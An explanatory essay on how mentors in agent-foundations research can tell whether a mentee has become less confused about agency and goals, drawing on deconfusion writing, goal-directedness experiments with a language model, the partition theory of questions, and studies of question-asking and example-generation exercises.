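# Signs That a Mentee Has Become Less Confused About Agency and Goals

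## What it means to be confused about agency and goals

Agency is the power to act and the use of that power, and a goal is an outcome that action aims at. Philosophers, economists and biologists use both ideas, as do AI safety researchers, who worry that a powerful system may pursue a goal its makers never intended. To assess that worry, they need an account of what it takes for a system to pursue anything. Researchers in a field called agent foundations are trying to develop one, mostly with mathematics and philosophy. People often enter the field under a mentor, an experienced researcher who has to judge whether the newcomer (the mentee) is thinking more clearly than a few months earlier.

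Mentors judge a mentee's confusion mostly by what the mentee says and writes. Four signs recur in mentors' writing and in the exercises they set: the mentee states a question so that its possible answers are clear, gives examples and counterexamples when asked, anticipates objections, and breaks a question into subquestions. Each is a *marker*, something a mentor can observe and take as a sign of reduced confusion. The four markers come from practice, and no published instrument combines them. Nobody has checked the combination against an independent measure.

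### The basic terms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent is a being with the capacity to act. The standard conception adds that the action is intentional, and the standard theory explains intentional action by its causes. For example, someone walks to the fridge because they want milk and believe there is some inside. The entry also describes rival conceptions, including the view that even beings incapable of intentional action can show genuine agency.

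Engineers define agency more loosely. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of AI systems that act with some independence, reports that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted. It instead uses a cluster of properties, including acting as if pursuing a particular objective. The *Agent Foundations* page on LessWrong, a web forum that the field uses heavily, describes agents as minds that try to make the things they want happen. A neutral definition would be that an agent is a system people describe as choosing actions to bring about outcomes, though they disagree about what a system must be like to deserve that description.

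*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's behaviour or inner workings are organised around reaching some outcome. People disagree about which of the two matters, since a system might behave as though it had a goal while nothing inside it corresponds to one. MacDermott and colleagues proposed a purely behavioural definition, which *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises. Under this definition, a decision is goal-directed with respect to some scoring of outcomes to the extent that the hypothesis "this decision optimises that score" predicts what the system does. The usual example is a mouse in a maze, whose goal-directedness towards cheese is at its maximum if it always takes the one best turn towards the cheese and at its minimum if it turns at random.

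The scoring is a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome, or each whole history, a number, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. Under uncertainty, the theory weights each number by its probability. Suppose the left corridor holds cheese half the time and nothing otherwise, the right corridor always holds a crumb, and the mouse's utilities are 10 for cheese, 4 for a crumb and 0 for nothing. Going left has an *expected utility* of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and going right has 4. The theory's slogan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so the mouse should go left. The mouse doesn't need to have these numbers in its head. According to the encyclopedia's article *Decision Theory*, a utility function can *represent* a rational agent's desires, and a good deal of confusion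 begins when someone takes this to mean that the agent contains the function.

### Why an experiment seldom settles the matter

A chemist supervising a student can often settle a disagreement by running an experiment. Researchers on agency also run experiments, some of them good, but these tend not to settle the point on which a mentor and a mentee disagree.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through grids one square at a time towards a marked goal square. The model chose the best move less often on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, which doesn't change its difficulty, made no significant difference. These results look like those of a system with one goal and limited skill. When the experimenters added a key that opened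 nothing, however, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In another layout, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key.

The model may have a second goal, to get keys, or it may have a single goal that it pursues while distracted. The experimenters conjecture that it learned to associate keys with progress in games. The counts are consistent with all three descriptions.

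They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read where the model placed itself and the goal square from its internal activity, which gave them a rough map of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map, which suggests that many failures came from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This evidence is limited, because the model's choices shifted only when the team altered the internal activity in every layer at once, so it remains unclear whether the recovered map drives the moves. Arghal and colleagues also write that there is no established methodology for attributing goals reliably.

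Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem is more fundamental than method. Without cheese in the maze, they suggest, every route is as good as every other, and a mouse searching for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. Even with cheese in the maze, the mouse's goal could be this piece, any piece, an end to hunger, or keeping the cheese from another mouse. Adding a condition to the description of a goal creates another candidate, which may fit the same behaviour equally well. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, and that measuring it only shows how well some formal model fits.

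An experimenter can respond by varying the maze. Swapping the cheese for bread, for example, rules out some candidates. This works only for the candidates someone has thought to list, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as tools if people state the assumptions behind them. Their strong conclusion may well be wrong, but a mentor needs only the weaker point. When a mentee proposes what "goal" *should mean*, a maze experiment can show that the proposal is awkward or leaves cases out, but it can't show that the proposal is false, as it can with a prediction about where the mouse will go.

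### Confusion and ignorance

Progress on questions like these is usually called *deconfusion*. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term in a November 2018 strategy post for the institute. It roughly means work that lets people think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares admitted that outsiders would have to recognise such progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible, and mentors have to judge a mentee's progress in the same way.

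The post uses infinity as its example. At age 10, Soares wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens when infinity is subtracted from both sides, which naively gives 8 = 0. By 20, Soares was no longer puzzled, having learned concepts that mathematicians, above all Georg Cantor, had worked out since 1700. On Cantor's approach, two collections have the same size if their members can be paired one to one. If eight new items are added in front of the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, the new items can be paired with the numbers 1 to 8 and each old number n with n + 8, so adding eight doesn't change the size. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer, so the step that led to 8 = 0 isn't allowed. At 20, Soares had no new data about infinity and, as Soares remarks, was no better a mathematician than the best of 1700, who had been just as confused as the 10-year-old.

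Ignorance is different from confusion. Someone who doesn't know what a theorem assumes usually knows roughly what they're missing and can look it up. In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion*, Adam Shimi (2021) imagines a textbook that answers all of a reader's questions perfectly well. The reader will still feel confused until they have studied it, but Shimi treats this feeling as a separate thing that deconfusion doesn't address.

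The two accounts don't quite match. There were plenty of textbooks on infinity by about 1990, so the 10-year-old's trouble looks like the kind Shimi excludes, while Soares treats it as the model case. We can probably reconcile them by looking at the state of the person's concepts, regardless of what has been published. A child who reasons with an "infinity" that both can and can't be subtracted is confused, even though a book may cure it, and Soares stresses that deconfusion passes from person to person. Agency research regularly produces both confusion that existing writing can resolve and confusion that it can't yet. A mentee who thinks every agent must have a table of utilities stored inside it can correct this by reading, but one who wonders where an agent ends and its environment begins may find that nobody has published an answer.

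Mentors can't simply ask mentees whether they are confused because, as Shimi observes, "Confusion doesn't usually declare itself". A confused person usually has a nagging feeling but can't say clearly what is wrong, and being able to say it would already be some deconfusion. This is why outward markers are of interest, though they can miss understanding that a mentee can't yet express clearly. Soares recalls that Michael Faraday had largely correct intuitions about electromagnetism but could convey them only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into three lines. A mentor who judged the young Faraday by how clearly he stated his questions might have underrated him.

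### Six forms, and what would show their absence

Shimi, who has also worked on formal accounts of goal-directedness, lists six forms of confusion. These are examples and come without tests, so matching them to the four markers takes judgement, and some match better than others.

The most obvious form of confusion is incoherence, where a mentee says one thing now and the opposite later because they follow a different intuition each time. For example, a mentee says on Monday that a chess program has no goals because it only executes code, and on Thursday that the program wants to keep its queen. Anticipating objections is the sign of progress to look for. Someone who can state the best case against "it only executes code" (for instance, that brains only fire neurons) is considering both intuitions at once and is less likely to be caught off guard by the second.

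Another confused mentee combines too many ideas: "Agency is planning, and having a boundary, and keeping yourself going, and being hard to predict, and maybe being conscious." Each item has some merit, but the list has no central idea. The mentee would show improvement by separating the subquestions and working out which items are part of what they are asking, which are separate topics, and which a system could lack and still count as an agent.

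Shimi's third form is named after the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which an arguer makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenge ends. The confused person does this alone and without noticing, by letting a word change its meaning between one thought and the next. This happens easily with "agent". *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out that software engineers use the word for programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy, while in philosophy agency involves intention and mental states as causes. So a mentee may make an argument in which every step sounds fine: "This product is an agent, since it plans and calls tools; agents act on their own intentions; so this product has intentions of its own." Stating the question so that its possible answers are clear will usually expose the switch, because the mentee has to say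 what "no" would mean, and "no, it doesn't call tools" and "no, it has no intentions" clearly answer different questions.

A concept may also cover too few cases, which Shimi calls underdeterminacy. The definition "a goal is whatever the system moves towards" works for the mouse and the cheese, but it doesn't help when the maze has no cheese. It also doesn't help with a variant from Rajcic and Søgaard in which a black hole replaces the cheese, so the mouse ends up there whichever way it turns. The sign of progress here is that the mentee can produce examples and counterexamples on demand. One good example isn't enough, because anyone can prepare one in advance.

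Disagreement without a crux is the only form of confusion here that needs two people. A crux is a point that would change one party's mind if it turned out the other way. Suppose two mentees argue for an hour over whether the company Amazon is an agent. One says that it obviously pursues profit, the other says that only its employees pursue anything, and neither can name a fact that would change their mind. Again, it helps to look for a question with clear answers, such as whether treating Amazon as a single planner predicts its prices better than modelling its departments separately. When they ask a question like this, they may also find that they never disagreed.

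The last form, inadequate language, fits the markers worst. In the MIRI post, Soares gives the example of dangers that seem to arise only once an AI system is "reasoning about the real world". The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify, because it reasons about a board. The phrase might mean that the possibilities the system considers include reality itself. Soares notes that ancient humans fail that test, since they had no idea that physical equations describe the universe, yet they reasoned about the world perfectly well. The phrase might instead mean that the system builds small representations of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's thoughts about a forest full of spirits would count as a representation and a chessboard would not. Soares suspects that these questions are themselves confused.

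This passage is awkward for anyone who wants to rely on the markers. Its writer produces counterexamples on demand and answers objections before anyone raises them, yet by his own account he doesn't have the concept. If anything would show that the language had become adequate, it would be a question whose answers can be stated without using the suspect phrase. Good counterexamples show only that the writer is no longer satisfied with bad answers, which is a real improvement over not noticing them but can come years before the insight.

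### Whether "confused" is the right word

Some people in the field object to the claim that we are confused about agency. Cole Wyeth (2026), in *We are confused about agency*, a LessWrong post of 17 February, observes that the title phrase partly signals membership in the research culture that grew up around MIRI. People usually offer it as a reason to delay AI development until certain mathematics is done. It is also unclear who "we" are. If the word means everyone, the speaker needs serious scholarship to support the claim, and if it means humanity at large, the remedy might be teaching rather than research.

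Wyeth objects mainly to the word "confused", which implies that people lack even the concepts they need to begin. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory all contribute a good deal to our understanding of agency, and they share powerful tools such as probability. Wyeth guesses, with about 65% confidence, that the word misdescribes the situation and that agency resembles biological life in having many mechanisms, some common principles, hard limits from physics, and no single secret. Wyeth would rather people named the narrower confusions that do exist, such as those about what it would mean for a learning system to have knowledge that humans can read, and about corrigibility, the property of reliably allowing someone else to correct you.

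Most of the replies were unconvinced. A later commenter calls the two main critics only Richard and Tsvi. Richard objects that expected utility theory, the current framework, has anomalies, which are clues to a better one. Physicists before Einstein were confused about space and time even though they had many equations that used them successfully. Richard's reply doesn't list the anomalies, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) offers candidates. It describes Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Expected utility theory suits Alexei, but it is much less suited to an agent that is part of the world it has to model. Such an agent has no clean boundary around it, is smaller than that world and must reason about itself. The classic defence of the theory is also disputed. It holds that anyone whose choices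 don't fit expected utility maximisation is liable to pick options that are worse by their own standards, but the Effective Altruism Forum post *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem establishes this.

Wyeth answers that the theory works well for ideal agents, and that there is no reason to expect an elegant theory for agents with limited time and computing power. Another commenter objects that a theory of limited agents ought to become the ideal theory as those limits are loosened. Wyeth agrees, provided that a clean theory of limited agents exists, which is the point in dispute. By then, both sides are comparing hunches about how often science produces tidy theories, and the commenter withdraws from the discussion.

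Tsvi's objection, that a rich literature is poor evidence that a field has the concepts it needs, is harder to answer. Biology had a large literature before Darwin too, and a biologist in 1900 had no notion of gene regulatory networks, the systems through which genes switch one another on and off, and could not have said what was missing. Tsvi also doubts that the narrower confusions can be separated from the large one. A mind that can rewrite itself may discard whichever part of it somebody has studied, and knowing which parts will last requires understanding minds fairly generally. Wyeth still thinks it is a mistake to aim at "what a mind is" when the target is, say, "what trust is".

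A mentor doesn't have to decide who is right about the phrase. The people who defend it in the thread turn to something more specific as soon as they explain it. One says that "confused about agency" means not knowing how to design an agent with useful properties that one can quantify, as a nuclear engineer can for a power plant. Wyeth objects only that the slogan doesn't convey this. For Tsvi, the confusion is largely about what stays fixed when a mind changes itself. Given a list of borderline cases, Wyeth readily classifies most of them: an ant swarm and Amazon are agents, evolution isn't, and a thermostat is a very weak agent or not one at all. Wyeth reports little confusion about what an agent is, and more about how agents work.

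A claim that a mentee is "less confused" needs to specify what they are less confused about. A mentee may have become much clearer on whether a utility function describes an agent's choices or sits inside the agent, but be no clearer on whether a company is one agent or thousands. In Shimi's definition, people deconfuse a concept with an application in mind, even if only curiosity, and look for the version of the idea that serves it. The MATS profile of Abram Demski, a mentor in that research programme, likewise names specific concepts, including agency, optimisation, trust and meaning. An end-of-term note that says "much less confused about agency" records an impression, whereas a second mentor could check a note that says "can now say what would count as the grid-walking model wanting the key".

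## Stating a question so that its possible answers are clear

A mentee who can say what would count as the grid-walking model wanting the key should also be able to say what would count as its not wanting the key. The first marker is the ability to lay out such possible answers to a question before anyone knows which is right. According to one influential theory of language, understanding a question is mostly this ability.

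### Questions as sets of answers

The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed in 1958 that knowing a question is the same as knowing what counts as an answer to it. Formal theories of questions commonly start from his work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who hears "Is the mouse hungry?" but can't describe how a hungry mouse would differ from a sated one understands little more than the question's grammar. Groenendijk and Stokhof point out in *Questions* that people use the word "question" in at least three ways, one of them for a type of sentence with its own word order and a question mark. A mentee can spend weeks rewording that sentence without getting clearer about what would answer it.

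Hamblin also held that the possible answers should exclude one another and together exhaust the possibilities. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof built a formal theory on this idea in 1984, and the title of their later lecture notes, *Partitioning Logical Space* (1990), sums it up. Let W be the set of all the ways things might be. A *partition* of W is a collection of subsets A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, called cells, that meets these conditions:

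- no cell is empty;
- no two cells share a member, so Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j;
- the cells together cover everything, so A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ = W.

Each cell is one complete answer. Two possibilities belong in the same cell exactly when the question has the same complete answer in both.

Suppose two mice, Pip and Dot, are in a maze with some cheese. There are four possibilities: both mice are after the cheese, only Pip is, only Dot is, or neither is. "Which of the mice are after the cheese?" puts each possibility in its own cell. "Is Pip after the cheese?" has two cells, with two possibilities in each. Anyone who can answer the first question completely can also answer the second, because every cell of the first fits inside a cell of the second. In the partition theory, the first question *entails* the second.

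A question isn't a partition if its answers overlap. In "Is the thermostat pursuing a goal or just obeying physics?", they overlap because a thermostat that pursues a goal also obeys physics. A question can also leave out cases. "Is the mouse heading for the cheese or wandering at random?" leaves out a mouse that always turns left. A third fault is a false presupposition. "Where does the chess program store its utility function?" has no correct location as an answer if the program doesn't contain one. Both the mouse and chess questions can leave out the actual situation, but the mouse question needs another answer, while the chess question has to be withdrawn until someone has established that the program has a utility function.

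A question can be clear even when its answers don't form a partition. The paper *Question meaning = resolution conditions* contrasts partition theories with answer-set theories, which identify a question with the set of its basic answers and allow more than one of them to be true. "What is an example of a system with two conflicting goals?" is clear, though it has many correct answers. The partition test is best kept for questions that are supposed to decide something. It also borrows from a theory that linguists and philosophers designed to describe what questions mean, not to grade the people who ask them.

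### One question, rewritten

Suppose someone asks "Does this language model really have goals?" about the model that moved through grids and sometimes picked up a key that opened nothing. The question has all three faults. "Yes" may mean that the model acts as if it had a goal, and "no" may mean that nothing inside it corresponds to one, so both can be true. Neither answer covers a model that pursues an outcome under one prompt and ignores it under the next. The word "really" also presupposes that there is a fact beyond how well a description fits the behaviour, and Rajcic and Søgaard deny that there is one.

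The mentee should begin by asking why anyone wants to know the answer. Suppose a team plans to use the model for a different task and fears that whatever drew it towards keys will distract it there too. This narrows the question to what the detours depend on. The mentee then looks for conditions under which the rival explanations would lead to different results. A second goal, a distraction and a learned link between keys and progress all fitted the original counts. They might not all fit the new counts if the prompt stated that the key opens nothing, and if the key were close to the route in some grids and ten moves away in others.

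The new question is whether the model still fetches the key when it knows the key is useless, and if so, from how far away. The mentee has to decide what "still" means. Here it means fetching the key in at least 5% of runs, compared with 17% in the original experiment. The 5% threshold is arbitrary and the whole test is an invented illustration, but setting a threshold makes it possible to list the answers.

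| Answer | What the runs would show | What would be different for the team |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves useless keys alone | Under 5% for both near and distant keys | The detours probably came from a mistake about what keys are for, so accurate information should prevent most of them |
| It takes a useless key only when this is cheap | At least 5% for near keys, under 5% for distant ones | Information isn't enough, but the model will probably waste little effort |
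| It goes out of its way for a useless key | At least 5% for distant keys | Keys compete with the assigned goal, so the team should look for a similar pull in the new task before relying on the model |

The mentee can check that this is a partition without running anything. Each of the two rates is either below 5% or not, which makes four combinations. The first two rows cover one each, and the third covers the other two. The question still presupposes that the model has taken in the notice about the key. If it ignored the notice, the team would learn much less from the third row. The mentee could address this by also asking the model what the key opens.

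The rewritten question covers only keys. It doesn't settle whether anything inside the model represents the key as something to get, or whether the model wants the key in the way a person would. Two mentees could agree that the second row is correct and still disagree about whether to call the behaviour a goal. The question also barely addresses the larger worry in AI safety about unintended goals. Some of these omissions are subquestions to take up separately. A mentee who has improved can list the omissions when asked, while one who has only learned the technique may treat fetching a distant key in 5% of runs as the definition of "having a goal".

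### When an expert can't do it

Soares tries to say what it means for an AI system to be "reasoning about the real world". Soares wants a question that partitions systems into two cells, "yes" and "no", and can already place some cases. Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo go under "no", even with implausibly large amounts of computing power, and ancient humans go under "yes". Soares lacks a rule that separates the two cells, since both rules tried in the post fail on cases like these.

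In the MIRI post, Soares writes that the passage is meant to gesture towards a confusion, not to offer coherent questions. The confusion prevents Soares from naming part of the alignment problem precisely. Soares regards this as a serious lack, since the post states that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". Soares would also have to take care not to talk nonsense when explaining even basic terms such as "optimization" and "aiming", and treats this as a sign of still being confused about them.

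An expert can therefore lack this marker and know it. A mentor can't tell from an unclear question alone whether someone is a beginner or has reached the limit of what anybody understands. Unlike a beginner, Soares can sort the easy cases, propose rules and say which case defeats each rule. A mentor can ask a mentee to do the same. "I'm still confused about this" is easy to say, and a mentee may have picked it up as good manners, so it is more informative when the mentee can also describe two failed attempts.

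### Who asks good questions

Psychologists have studied whether people who know more ask better questions, though not questions about agency. Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, began with an observation from a seminar for beginning programmers, where the beginners asked little and the experts ended up dominating the discussion. They recruited 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers and gave half 25 to 50 minutes of training on a simple text editor. Everyone then learned a different editor from either an easy or a hard manual, reading a sentence or two at a time and saying every thought and question aloud.

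Some people talk more than others, so the experimenters scaled each student's count by the number of questions that student had asked while learning an unfamiliar board game. With the easy manual, novices asked about more points than trained students did, averaging 2.1 to the trained students' 0.8. With the hard manual, novices asked about fewer, averaging 1.1 to the trained students' 1.8. The novices with the hard manual were still turning back to earlier pages, which Miyake and Norman take as a sign that they were trying to understand but didn't know what to ask. A mentee who has no questions about a paper on agency may therefore have understood it or may be lost.

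One of their measures comes closer to the marker. They counted questions that carried a candidate answer, such as "Is NED a person?", as opposed to "What does NED stand for?" The first kind shows that the asker can name at least one possible answer. On the hard manual, trained students and novices did not differ significantly on this measure (0.7 and 0.6 after scaling). "Is NED a person?" has two mutually exclusive answers that cover every possibility, but the person asking it is very confused, because NED was the text editor. So a mentor has to consider whether the listed answers are plausible, as well as the form of the question.

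*Question Asking During Tutoring* (Graesser and Person, 1994) compared the questions that 27 college students asked in tutoring with their exam scores in a research methods course. Each student had one tutoring session in each half of the course. Students who asked more questions tended to score lower in the first half (a correlation of −0.56), but the correlation was weak in the second (−0.12). Students who asked a larger share of reasoning questions, such as why, how and what-if questions, tended to score higher (0.36 in the first half and 0.47 in the second). These figures are rough because there were so few students. The topics also changed between the halves, so the rise from 0.36 to 0.47 may have nothing to do with practice, and the study wasn't designed to show that asking better questions causes learning.

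A why-question can be deep and still hopelessly vague, so this doesn't support the marker. Graesser and Person rated separately how fully a question's words specified the information wanted, and their correlations with exam scores don't include this rating. "What are those?" rates low on specificity, and "What are the variables in the factorial design in Experiment 1?" rates high. Only about 2% of all questions reached the high level, and the tutors, who knew the material well, did no better than the students. In conversation, then, even people who understand a subject seldom state their questions fully, because the listener fills in the rest. A mentor who wants to use this marker should explicitly ask the mentee to state the question, preferably in writing, and shouldn't draw conclusions from how the mentee talks.

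Graesser and Person also list conditions, drawn from earlier work by van der Meij, that a genuine request for information must meet. The asker must believe that the question's presuppositions are true and that an answer exists, and must be able to tell whether a reply is an answer. The last condition is essentially the same as this section's marker, and a mentor can test for it by offering a reply that sounds relevant but answers a different question. Graesser and Person acknowledge that students also ask sophisticated questions to impress the teacher, and that motive is likely to be stronger when the teacher is also judging how confused they are.

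### Finding a problem before stating it

Other studies concern the stage before anyone has a question to state. In the 1960s Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels watched 31 art students, one at a time, choose from 27 objects, arrange them and draw a still life. Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* reports that about half the students settled quickly on an arrangement and spent the rest of the session developing it. The others kept handling objects, rearranging them, erasing and starting again. The researchers scored how much each student explored before drawing, using measures such as how many objects the student touched and how unusual the chosen ones were. Artists and critics then rated the drawings without knowing who had made them. Students who explored more made drawings that the judges found more original, though not better crafted.

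Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students. Of the 11 who had explored least, eight had left art altogether. Sawyer, whose doctoral adviser was Csikszentmihalyi, calls the findings decisive. That seems too strong for a sample of 27 people in a profession where money and luck matter a lot, but the follow-up was long and the pattern is striking.

Later results are mixed. *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, 2016) lists correlations from 0.13 to 0.54 for the 1971 report on the art students. Bouchard and Drauden used a similar method in 1976, but their correlations run from −0.45 to 0.65, so it is hard to say whether they support the earlier finding. Moore replicated the finding with middle-school writers in 1985, according to HKU's *Problem finding in art*. Abdulla gives Moore's correlation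 as 0.59, but the sample was so small that the plausible range is 0.13 to 0.84.

Across 40 studies and 6,649 people, Abdulla found an average correlation of 0.22 between problem finding and creativity (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32), which accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. For science and mathematics, the correlation was 0.16. Without one very large study that had a correlation of 0.99, the overall average falls to 0.196. Results varied between studies far more than chance would produce, and a statistical test showed the lopsided pattern that can arise when weak results go unpublished. The journal article *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) reports the same number of studies and participants, so it isn't independent confirmation.

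None of these studies measured conceptual confusion, and making an original drawing is very different from giving a clear account of agency. If the findings apply here at all, they suggest caution about when to ask for a clear question. Asked after ten minutes what they were going to draw, the students who were still exploring would often have given a poor answer, and those who had settled early would have sounded better. A mentor who demands a precise question in the first week may get one from the mentee who has explored least, perhaps as a premature formal definition.

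### Swapping in an easier question

The simplest way to get a clear question is to replace the hard one with an easier one. A mentee who started with "Does this language model really have goals?" might later ask "Does the model take a shortest route in at least 90% of grids?" The new question passes every test in the partition theory because its answers don't overlap and cover every possibility, and an afternoon's work would settle it.

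To catch the swap, the mentor can ask the mentee to imagine learning that each answer is true, and to say what they would then conclude about their original worry. If the model does take a shortest route in 90% of grids, the team still doesn't know whether keys will distract it in its new task, and a car's navigation system can find shortest routes too. If the model doesn't, it may simply have a poor map of the grid, as the experiment with the probes suggested. Neither answer settles the worry, so the mentee has changed the subject. The question about useless keys is better, because the third answer would change the team's plans and the first would remove much of the worry.

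Each possible answer to the new question should settle the original one. This is usually too much to ask, because the original question was too unclear to have a definite set of answers. A more realistic standard is that at least two of the new answers lead to different conclusions about the original worry. A question that meets only this lower standard partly replaces the original, and the mentee should be able to say what it leaves out.

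People also replace a question with a grander one. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt describes newcomers who ask "what even is alignment?" tsvibt considers such questions important and still open, but thinks people often ask them because that assumption is the easiest to question, and so avoid hearing what someone in the field is trying to tell them. tsvibt also warns against talking only about "nice, empirical, mathematical things", which means looking where it is easiest to look rather than where the answer is likely to be. The post draws on about ten years of research and some mentoring, and tsvibt says it offers no evidence. Still, the two warnings are useful together to a mentor, because a mentee who has just learned to avoid one mistake is quite likely to make the other.

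Easier questions are often worth asking. Cantor asked whether the members of two collections can be paired one to one, which is a much narrower question than "What is infinity?" and turned out to be the right place to begin. A mentee may reasonably work on the shortest-route question first, as long as they say what it is a step towards.

The check depends on the mentee stating the worry honestly, and a mentee can defeat it by narrowing the worry to fit the new question ("what really concerned me was route length"). They may do this without noticing, particularly after a month's work on the easier question. It helps if the mentee writes the worry down at the start, however clumsily, and keeps that version. The mentor can then show the new question and its possible answers to someone else who shares the original worry, and ask which answers, if any, would change their mind.

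## Producing examples and counterexamples on demand

A mentee can list the possible answers to a question without knowing what one of its words applies to. The question "Is this mouse goal-directed?" has two answers, yes and no, but they are only useful to someone who can describe a mouse that fits each. Mentors check this by asking for examples of each.

### Wentworth's exercises

John Wentworth, a mentor in the MATS programme, spent the summer of 2022 testing ways to train researchers. *MATS Models*, Wentworth's account of the methods, includes exercises for keeping in mind a *prototypical example*, a concrete case that stands in for whatever is under discussion. A participant picks a technical paper from an unfamiliar field and reads the abstract, stopping after each sentence to sketch a concrete example of what it might be about, guessing if necessary. A partner complains whenever the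 example is too vague. The pair then does the same with an abstract argument, which one person explains while the other keeps asking for examples. Wentworth reports that almost no one is annoying enough in the partner's role.

The partner has to be annoying because vague examples are easy to mistake for concrete ones. A mentee asked for an example of a goal-directed system might say "an AI optimising some objective". If the partner keeps pressing, the mentee might say "a game-playing program", then "a chess program that gives up a pawn because it has found a forced mate". Only the last answer is concrete enough for testing a claim, since we can ask whether the program would still give up the pawn if the mate weren't there.

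In a related workshop, Wentworth tells the partner to ask questions but not contribute ideas, because it is easy to overwrite someone's half-formed intuition with a different one. A mentor assessing a mentee has another reason to hold back, since an example the mentor partly supplied is poor evidence of what the mentee understands.

Wentworth quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on doing this alone. When mathematicians described a theorem, Feynman built an example as they listed its conditions. A set became a ball, two disjoint sets became two balls, and the balls changed colour or grew hair as the mathematicians added conditions. When they stated the theorem, Feynman compared it with his hairy green ball and, if it didn't fit, said "False!" An example built this way satisfies every condition, but it needn't have the extra features that can make a false theorem look true in a familiar case.

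In another, harder exercise, participants look for three examples of a stable equilibrium that don't resemble anything they have thought of as one before, then ask what the concept suggests is interesting about each. Wentworth lists "agents" and "optimization" among the alternative concepts to try. Wentworth thinks that people often fail to use a concept because they don't notice that it applies, and that looking for unfamiliar examples leads them to borderline cases, where they learn which parts of the concept are essential. The exercise gets harder as people learn more, because they have already seen more examples.

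The mouse, the thermostat and the chess program have already been used as examples of a "goal-directed system". A mentee might instead offer a climbing bean, whose tip sweeps in circles until it meets a pole, or a committee that keeps finding reasons to postpone its own abolition although no member cares about keeping it. With the committee, unlike the mouse, it is unclear whose goal this is. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) provides a cleaner example of this problem. In a common type of learning system, one part (the actor) chooses actions that another part (the critic) will rate highly, while the critic's only objective is to predict the reward accurately. The pair behaves as though it maximises the reward, although neither part does.

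Wentworth doesn't know how often people should repeat the workshops or whether the skills last, but he says participants report high value from doing each one once. One participant's account, *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, likewise says the exercises helped with acquiring and practising some of the skills. These reports are encouraging, but people can enjoy an exercise and find it useful without becoming less confused.

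### What different cases test

A typical case of goal-directedness is a mouse that reaches the cheese wherever someone puts it. A mentee who can't produce such a case probably doesn't understand the concept at all, but producing one shows very little, because it is the first example in nearly everything they have read.

Borderline cases show whether the mentee knows what a judgment about goals depends on. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow is still wanting cheese, and whether a mouse wants cheese if it wants it with olives but not on its own. The mentee's explanation matters more than the verdict. "It depends on whether we're predicting what the mouse does now or what it is preparing for" is a better answer than a confident yes.

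A near miss has almost everything a real instance has but lacks one essential feature. Suppose a marble rolls down a sloping maze and ends up at the cheese from every starting point, as a keen mouse would. If someone moves the cheese, the marble still rolls to the old spot. It lacks sensitivity to where the cheese is, a condition that is easy to overlook when the mouse is the only example. Rajcic and Søgaard have a cruder case, the "cheese-craving stone", which takes the mouse's place in the maze. It can't move, so its best available behaviour is the same as random behaviour.

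A counterexample to a mentee's own claim is a case that meets every condition in the claim, yet the claim is wrong about it. This is probably the most revealing kind of example to ask for, because the mentee has to argue against something they have just said. Mentors also ask for counterexamples to plans, which overlaps with anticipating objections. Definitions are easier to test than plans, because the mentee only has to check whether a case fits the words, not predict what will happen.

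### A definition that excludes nothing

Suppose a mentee says, "A goal-directed system is one that maximises a utility function." This sounds like standard decision theory, and it fits the typical case. The mouse that always finds the cheese maximises a function that gives 1 for cheese and 0 for no cheese.

The smallest useful maze has one turn. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse smells which side the cheese is on before turning. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every history of observations and actions. In this maze, a policy only has to assign a turn to each smell, so there are four policies. Turning left regardless of the smell doesn't look goal-directed. But suppose the utility function gives 1 to every history in which the mouse turns left and 0 to the rest. The expected utilities of the four policies under this function and the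 cheese-based one are as follows.

| Policy | If turning left is worth 1 | If getting the cheese is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | 1 | 0.5 |
| Turn towards the cheese | 0.5 | 1 |
| Turn away from the cheese | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always turn right | 0 | 0.5 |

In the middle column, the mouse that ignores the cheese comes out best. By the mentee's definition it is goal-directed.

The same trick works for any policy in any environment. Call the policy π, and let h be a complete history. Define

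U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

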